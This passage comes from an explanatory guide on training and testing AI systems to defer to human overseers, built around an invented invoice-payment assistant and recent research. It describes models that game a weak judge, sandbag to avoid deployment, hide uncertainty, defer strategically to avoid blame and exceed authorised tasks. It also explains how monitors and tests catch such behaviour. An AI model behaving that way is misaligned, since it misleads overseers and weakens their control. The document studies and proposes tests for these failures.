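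This reward and Ask-F1 can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent finds all four gaps but also asks ten useless questions, while another asks only two questions, both useful.

| | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four useful questions, ten useless | 1.2 | 44% |
| Two useful questions, none useless | 1.1 | 67% |

The first agent scores higher on the training reward, while the second scores higher on Ask-F1. The extra questions may be worth asking on a benchmark where one missed gap fails the task. An officer with limited time would want a larger deduction for useless questions.

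Rewarding only relevant questions removes the incentive to ask empty ones such as "Please confirm payment 4471", which would lose 0.1 here. But someone has to list the gaps in advance so that a program can identify the relevant questions.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose, although the reward gave no credit for solving the task. Models trained on only one kind of task got better at asking on the other kind too. The test sets were small, with 30 tasks each.

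Trinh and colleagues conclude from this transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone. But every task in the benchmark contains at least three gaps, so a model that had merely learned to expect gaps everywhere would also have improved on both kinds of task. Because the benchmark has no complete tasks, it can't show whether the trained model asks questions when nothing is missing.

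This could matter a great deal for the payment assistant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices have gaps and the assistant asks four questions about every invoice. If 80% of its questions about the incomplete invoices are useful, it would do well on a benchmark containing only incomplete invoices. In use, the officer would receive 4,000 questions, of which 160 would be useful.

Adding complete tasks to the training set should help, since the model would lose 0.1 for every question it asked about them. It would also change when asking raises the expected reward. If half the tasks were complete and the model couldn't tell which, a question that is useful 30% of the time on an incomplete task would be useful only 15% of the time overall.

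Even with complete tasks included, the assistant would lose 0.1 for asking about a €2 million transfer with perfect paperwork, so decisions reserved for humans need an exemption from the penalty here too.

### What a confidence report tracks

If the company relies on confidence reports instead of questions, it needs to know what those reports measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the second, it received its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to say "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it stated its confidence.

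Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Both were measured with the ranking score used earlier for RLCR, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across eight models, the score was on average 0.16 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness, though stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance.

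This gap could arise even if a model's confidence measures only its chance of being right. If the model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its confidence will predict that choice very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything that the probability the model assigned to its chosen option could explain. In models that answer without lengthy reasoning, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The remainder of the stated confidence still predicted the later choice, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49.

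This test assumes that the option's probability captures nearly all of the model's evidence about whether that option is right. That is doubtful for models that reason at length, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option's probability did in four of seven comparisons. The evidence is more direct for Gemma 4, one of the other models. A probe of its internal state just after it answered predicted the later choice with a score of 0.94, but correctness with a score of only 0.66.

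For the payment assistant, a low report might therefore mean mainly that the assistant wouldn't have stood by its decision. The officer would still miss incorrect payments that the assistant is ready to defend. Training with the Brier score might tie the reports more closely to correctness, but Kumaran's experiments tested existing models and did not try this.

A model's report can also leave out information that the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work by Cacioli on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the time, these models stated close to the maximum confidence, whether or not they were right. Yet on the same questions, probes of their internal states separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.6 to 0.8. The models held some information about their errors that their stated confidence didn't convey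 to the reader. This isn't evidence of concealment, since a model that had never learned to turn its internal signal into a percentage would behave the same way.

The company can't settle the matter by asking the assistant whether it would hide its doubts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of how they would behave had an average correlation of only +0.04 with what they did, and that the models understated their harmful behaviour. Their answers about how AI assistants in general would behave predicted their own behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.16. This suggests that the models were drawing on general knowledge about AI systems and had little knowledge of themselves.

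### Rewarding disclosure separately

If admitting doubt lowers the reward for a decision, the developer can reward the admission separately. OpenAI did this when it trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce what it calls confessions. After answering, the model receives a system message telling it to write a report that lists the instructions the answer had to follow, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets more for admitting the shortcut.

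In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations left unconfessed must be higher. If a quarter of the responses broke an instruction, for example, the model would have failed to confess about 18% of the violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model didn't recognise. Separate rewards can't help with those, because the model has nothing to disclose.

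One experiment comes closer to testing concealment. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and a weaker model that counted badly judged both its answers and its confessions. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but labelled each sentence in its answer with the required number. Tricks like this fooled the judge more often as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

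The same model therefore presented its work as correct where that was rewarded and admitted the failure where honesty was rewarded. This fits concealment well but isn't conclusive, because the model may have discovered some of its errors only when it checked its answer for the confession.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weak judge might be enough to reward honest confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward. Denying the cheat in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheat earns more than denying it.

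This argument is weaker when the assistant has to disclose doubt. A judge can check the log if the assistant admits that it skipped a check on a supplier's bank details, but nothing in the log can confirm or refute its claim that it was only 60% sure of a decision. Training with the Brier score can teach the assistant to report honest probabilities over many cases, but it requires known right answers, which confession training doesn't. A company could use both, with confidence reports where it knows the right answers and confessions for skipped checks and unclear instructions.

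Barak and colleagues later ran an improved version of the training. When the new model had misbehaved, it was more likely to admit it and to say which instruction it had broken. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and so had a reason to answer badly. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below that threshold. Similarly, a payment assistant could admit that it hadn't asked the officer but not mention that asking would have lowered its reward.

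A confession also covers only what the system is asked about. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the system's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In many of their tests, a monitor with access to confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions weren't designed to reveal.

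Other designs separate disclosure from the decision differently. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the weights that produce the answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has the model insert a marker into its reasoning when it becomes unsure. The marker could prompt a question before the model finishes, but the model still gives some wrong answers without inserting a marker. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues for a protected reward for disclosing uncertainty but reports no experiments.

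If the assistant admits its doubts about a payment only after the money has left, the admission is of little use to the officer. The company could ask for the report first and hold the payment until a program has read it. The program would then send doubtful payments to her, which brings back the problem from the ask-cost example. If those reviews lower the assistant's reward in a later round of training, the assistant again has a reason to leave its doubts out of the report. The company therefore has to record the time the officer spends on reviews somewhere that training doesn't use.

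## Testing a trained system for degenerate deference

A reward that looks right can still produce a system that defers in the wrong cases, so developers have to test the trained system itself. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

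The training reward and the deferral rate are the easiest numbers to collect, but neither shows whether a system defers sensibly. The table gives invented figures for two assistants, A and B, that process the same 1,000 invoices. They are equally accurate on each kind of invoice, and each defers on 30% of the total.

| Kind of invoice | Number | Assistant right if it decides | Officer right | Deferred by A | Deferred by B |
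|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved (above €50,000) | 50 | 98% | 90% | 50 | 0 |
| Doubtful, from suppliers the officer knows | 250 | 60% | 90% | 250 | 50 |
| Technical contracts | 250 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 250 |
| Routine | 450 | 98% | 96% | 0 | 0 |

A passes the officer the payments reserved for her and the doubtful invoices that she handles better than it does. B decides the reserved payments itself and passes her the technical contracts, which she handles worse than it does. Yet B is right on 87.1% of the invoices it keeps, compared with 84.4% for A, and it earns 340 points to A's 264 under the ternary reward with λ = 3. If training turned A into B, the reward would rise while the number of correct final decisions fell from 861 to 755.

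The curve can also rise during always-defer collapse, as it did in the earlier example where abstaining on everything scored better than answering everything.

Six tests can help tell these failures from sound behaviour. Before running them, the company should freeze the assistant and set aside invoices that the assistant never trained on. The company needs to know the right answer for each invoice, and the officer should decide them all without seeing the assistant's answers.

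| Test | Sound system | Always-defer collapse | Strategic deferral | Hidden uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force answers on deferred cases | Many errors, except on reserved decisions | Few errors on easy cases | Many errors | Few deferred cases to test; many errors among kept ones |
| Plot deferral against difficulty and stakes | Rises with difficulty; near 100% on reserved decisions | Near 100% everywhere | Rises with difficulty or blame; low on easy reserved decisions | Low at every difficulty |
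| Follow deferred cases to their outcomes | Officer improves ordinary decisions | Little gain, or a loss | Possible loss while the assistant's own record improves | Little change, since few cases reach her |
| Weaken the overseer | Ordinary deferrals fall; reserved ones continue | No change | No change if the reward ignored her results | Few deferrals before or after |
| Raise the ask cost | Ordinary deferrals fall gradually; reserved ones continue | No change, or a sudden drop | Deferrals last longest where errors cost the assistant most | Doubt disappears from its reports |
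| Compare stated confidence with repeated samples | Low confidence where samples disagree | Low confidence even where samples agree | Low confidence on blame-prone cases even where samples agree | High confidence where samples disagree |

### Forced answers

The tester reruns the assistant on each deferred invoice without the option to defer. If the assistant gets most of the ordinary invoices right, as Che and colleagues' collapsed model did with easy questions, it probably had little reason to pass them on.

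This test can detect collapse but not strategic deferral. When forced to answer the ordinary invoices they had deferred, A and B would both be right 60% of the time. A wrong forced answer may also be deliberate, since some models have underperformed when their instructions gave them a reason to. To check for this, the tester could briefly train a copy of the assistant on correct answers. A large jump in accuracy would suggest the assistant already had the ability.

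Some invoices lack information that the assistant needs. The tester should run the assistant on these invoices with and without the missing facts, much as HiL-Bench does. If the assistant succeeds only when it has the facts, it was right to ask for them.

Making the assistant answer cases it deferred doesn't show when it should have asked for help but didn't. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) measure this with the missed-support error, the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. Nobody normally learns what help would have changed when the agent acts alone, so their method also asks for help on a small random share of the cases the agent would otherwise handle alone.

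Suppose the officer checks a random 70 of the 700 invoices that an assistant handled without deferring, and corrects mistakes on four. That suggests about 40 of the 700 were cases where deferring would have fixed a mistake. If deferring turned a wrong answer into a right one on 60 other invoices, the missed-support error is 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four corrections. An assistant that defers on everything has a missed-support error of zero, so the company has to read this measure alongside the deferral rate.

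### Difficulty and stakes

Large payments are often also difficult, so the tester has to vary difficulty and stakes separately. The tester can measure difficulty by the assistant's error rate over repeated forced answers, and can vary the stakes by changing the amount on an otherwise identical invoice from €4,000 to €400,000.

B looks at least as sensible as A when deference is plotted only against difficulty. B defers on 60% of the hard ordinary invoices and A on 50%, and neither defers on routine ones. Plotting deference against stakes reveals the difference, because A defers on every reserved payment and B on none.

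A similar comparison can detect blame avoidance. The tester keeps the invoice the same and changes only whether the records would trace a mistake to the assistant. If the assistant defers more when a mistake would be traced to it, it is responding to blame rather than to difficulty or the officer's authority.

Failures on reserved decisions should be rare, so this test needs many examples. If the assistant defers on all 50 reserved payments, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 reserved payments without a failure.

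### What deferral changed

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral as an intervention whose effect researchers can measure, like a new drug. The average effect on the deferred cases is

human accuracy on those cases − model accuracy on the same cases.

The model's accuracy is measured from its forced answers. On deferred cases, deferring changes A's accuracy by 90% − 66.3%, a gain of 23.7 percentage points, and B's by 48.3% − 60%, a loss of 11.7 points. Multiplying by the 30% deferral rate gives the change in overall accuracy, which is a gain of 7.1 points for A and a loss of 3.5 for B. A's figure includes about four extra mistakes on reserved payments, which the company should report separately as mistakes that result from giving the officer authority over those payments.

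Palomba and colleagues evaluated seven deferring systems on five datasets. On a set of hate-speech posts, when the best system deferred 10% of cases, the human labels were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model's on those cases. On a set of galaxy images, deferring 10% or 20% of cases raised overall accuracy slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Above 30%, the estimated effect was negative.

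An average can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferral improved accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. The company could make the same comparison between large and small suppliers.

Random deferral is a useful control, because passing cases to a better decision-maker can help even if the system chooses them badly. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that could hand decisions to a larger one during simulated household tasks. Alone, the small model completed about 68% of tasks. Handing over decisions at random raised this to 77%, and handing over those with high uncertainty raised it to 81%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing well. In the invoice example, deferring a random 30% of cases would give 79.4% overall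 accuracy, so A's 86.1% shows good selection, while B's 75.5% is worse than random selection would achieve.

An outside auditor who cannot force the system to answer can compare decisions just on either side of the deferral threshold, as Palomba and colleagues do. If final accuracy jumps where deferral begins, deferring helps on cases near the threshold. The method does not measure the effect on other cases, and it assumes that the human's and the model's accuracy both change smoothly around the threshold. Most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

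Under the ask-cost rule with λ = 4 and c = 0.25, the officer should be 5 points more accurate than the payment assistant at the threshold. A much larger jump would mean that the assistant asks too rarely. The company could make the same comparison at the €50,000 limit, but a cluster of payments just below the limit would make it unreliable and would also suggest that the assistant is splitting payments.

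### The READY framework

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn the combined result of an agent and its reviewer into a pass-or-fail test. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), calculates reliability as

coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases.

The evaluation tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searches the patient's record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. Verdicts with confidence below a set threshold go to human review.

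Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, picking the one that needed the least review while exceeding the 76% reliability target by at least 5 points. They then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the extra margin, compared with 46% without it.

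| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and only full review reached the target on the first half of the cases. It therefore deferred on every case and got the highest reliability score, so the score means little without the review rate.

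READY can use the measured outcomes of deferred cases, but Chatrath and colleagues did not follow those cases to review. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, which also explains Gemini's score. An assumption like this can hide strategic deferral. In the invoice example, the officer is right on about 80% of all invoices. If the company assumed the same figure for the deferred ones, it would estimate overall accuracy at about 85% for B and 83% for A. B's true accuracy is 75.5% and A's is 86.1%, so the assumption would make the less accurate system look better.

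### A less accurate overseer

READY also calculates how accurate the reviewer must be on deferred cases for each system to qualify. The minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. These minimums show how much each result depends on the reviewer, but not whether the system would keep deferring to a weaker one.

To test that, the company can replace the officer with a program that repeats her recorded decisions but changes some to wrong ones, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The assistant needs some way to notice the drop, such as a list of her recent decisions and their results, because otherwise unchanged behaviour proves nothing.

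With λ = 4 and c = 0.25, the threshold for ordinary invoices should fall from 0.85 to 0.55. The assistant should therefore start deciding invoices on which it has a 70% chance of being right, while still referring every reserved payment to the officer. If it also defers less often on reserved payments, it was deferring because the officer was accurate, not because she had the authority to decide. If nothing changes, it may have learned to defer constantly, or its reward may have ignored what happened after the handover.

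Retraining the assistant with the weaker officer tests the reward as well. The earlier design gave a net bonus of 1.75 for deferring on reserved payments. For an assistant that is 99% accurate, this is enough only while

1.75 > 5 × (0.99 − h),

which means while the officer's accuracy h is above 64%. At 60%, training would teach the assistant to decide reserved payments itself, even though the bonus had looked safely large for an officer who was right 80% of the time.

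Evaluators should separately test the assistant with the officer replaced by someone who has no authority over payments. A sound assistant keeps deferring to a less accurate officer but not to an impostor.

### A different ask cost

The tester next raises the penalty for asking in small steps and plots the deferral rate for ordinary and reserved decisions. Models may respond only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, so the tester may need to train several copies of the assistant, each with a different penalty. If the assistant reports its confidence, the tester can change the program's threshold instead.

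If the test invoices vary smoothly in difficulty, ordinary deferrals should fall gradually. A sudden drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero suggests that the assistant barely distinguishes between the invoices, as can happen under a flat bonus. The invented example would produce a sudden drop even in a system that defers properly, because all 250 doubtful invoices have the same chance of error.

Coarse confidence reports can also cause jumps in how many cases a system sends for review. In the READY study, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate when thresholds were chosen, and Qwen's confidence scores were better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen far exceeded the reliability target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across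 many reliability targets.

Accuracy on the kept cases should rise as the confidence threshold for keeping a case rises. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy rises at every step only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. If the assistant is right on 90% of invoices reported between 0.7 and 0.8 but on only 85% of those reported above 0.8, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes the more accurate group and lowers accuracy on the kept cases to 85%.

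Changes over time can break this pattern. Doku tested film recommendations on later data, using the number of past observations as the measure of confidence. As the confidence threshold rose, accuracy fell at three steps, which was no better than abstaining at random. With measures based on disagreement among several models and on how recent the data were, accuracy fell at only one or two steps. An assistant that trusts a supplier because of hundreds of past invoices could fail similarly after the supplier's account is hacked. The company should therefore repeat the test on its most recent invoices.

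### Stated confidence and repeated samples

The last test runs the assistant on the same invoice 20 times, with some randomness in its output, and compares the spread of its decisions with its stated confidence. If it pays 12 times and refuses eight times but states 95% confidence, it is leaving out uncertainty that shows in its decisions. If all 20 decisions agree and are right but it states 5% confidence, its confidence reports have probably collapsed.

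Agreement does not prove that a decision is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The tester should check both measures against the known answers. Piatrashyn and colleagues note that no method of estimating a language model's uncertainty is best for every model and task, whether the method uses word probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence.

The test's usefulness also depends on which part of the output the tester measures. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from the household tasks as right or wrong. A measure of the small model's uncertainty over its next word separated right steps from wrong ones with a ranking score of 0.71 when applied to the chosen action and 0.60 when applied to the reasoning before it. For the payment assistant, the tester should therefore compare the final decisions to pay or refuse, not the wording of the reasoning.

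The tester can distinguish concealment from poor self-knowledge by repeating the test on copies trained with different penalties for reporting doubt. If stated confidence rises with the penalty while the samples disagree just as much, concealment is the more likely explanation.

### Records from deployed agents

In February 2026, Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in ordinary use. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. TechRadar reported that Claude Code asked about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, while human oversight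 fell from 87% on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones.

A sound system could ask more questions on complex tasks, but B would too, because it would refer hard cases to the officer that the officer handles worse. The records don't show what the agent would have done without an answer, or whether the answer improved the result. Users also choose which tasks to give the agent, and the product changes over time, so trends may not reflect a change in the model's tendency to ask.

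Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption. A separate classifier, rather than the agent, triggers these interruptions when it blocks an action, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the agent would choose to ask.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Users may be approving requests without looking, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. The 97% figure also excludes requests that users never see, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

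Planting known errors gives better evidence. In the same article, Anthropic describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic checks.

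The company can run a similar test by adding fake invoices with known faults to the officer's queue and blocking any payment on them. If she catches fewer faults late in the day, the assistant's later deferrals provide less oversight than its earlier ones, even though her name is on every approval.
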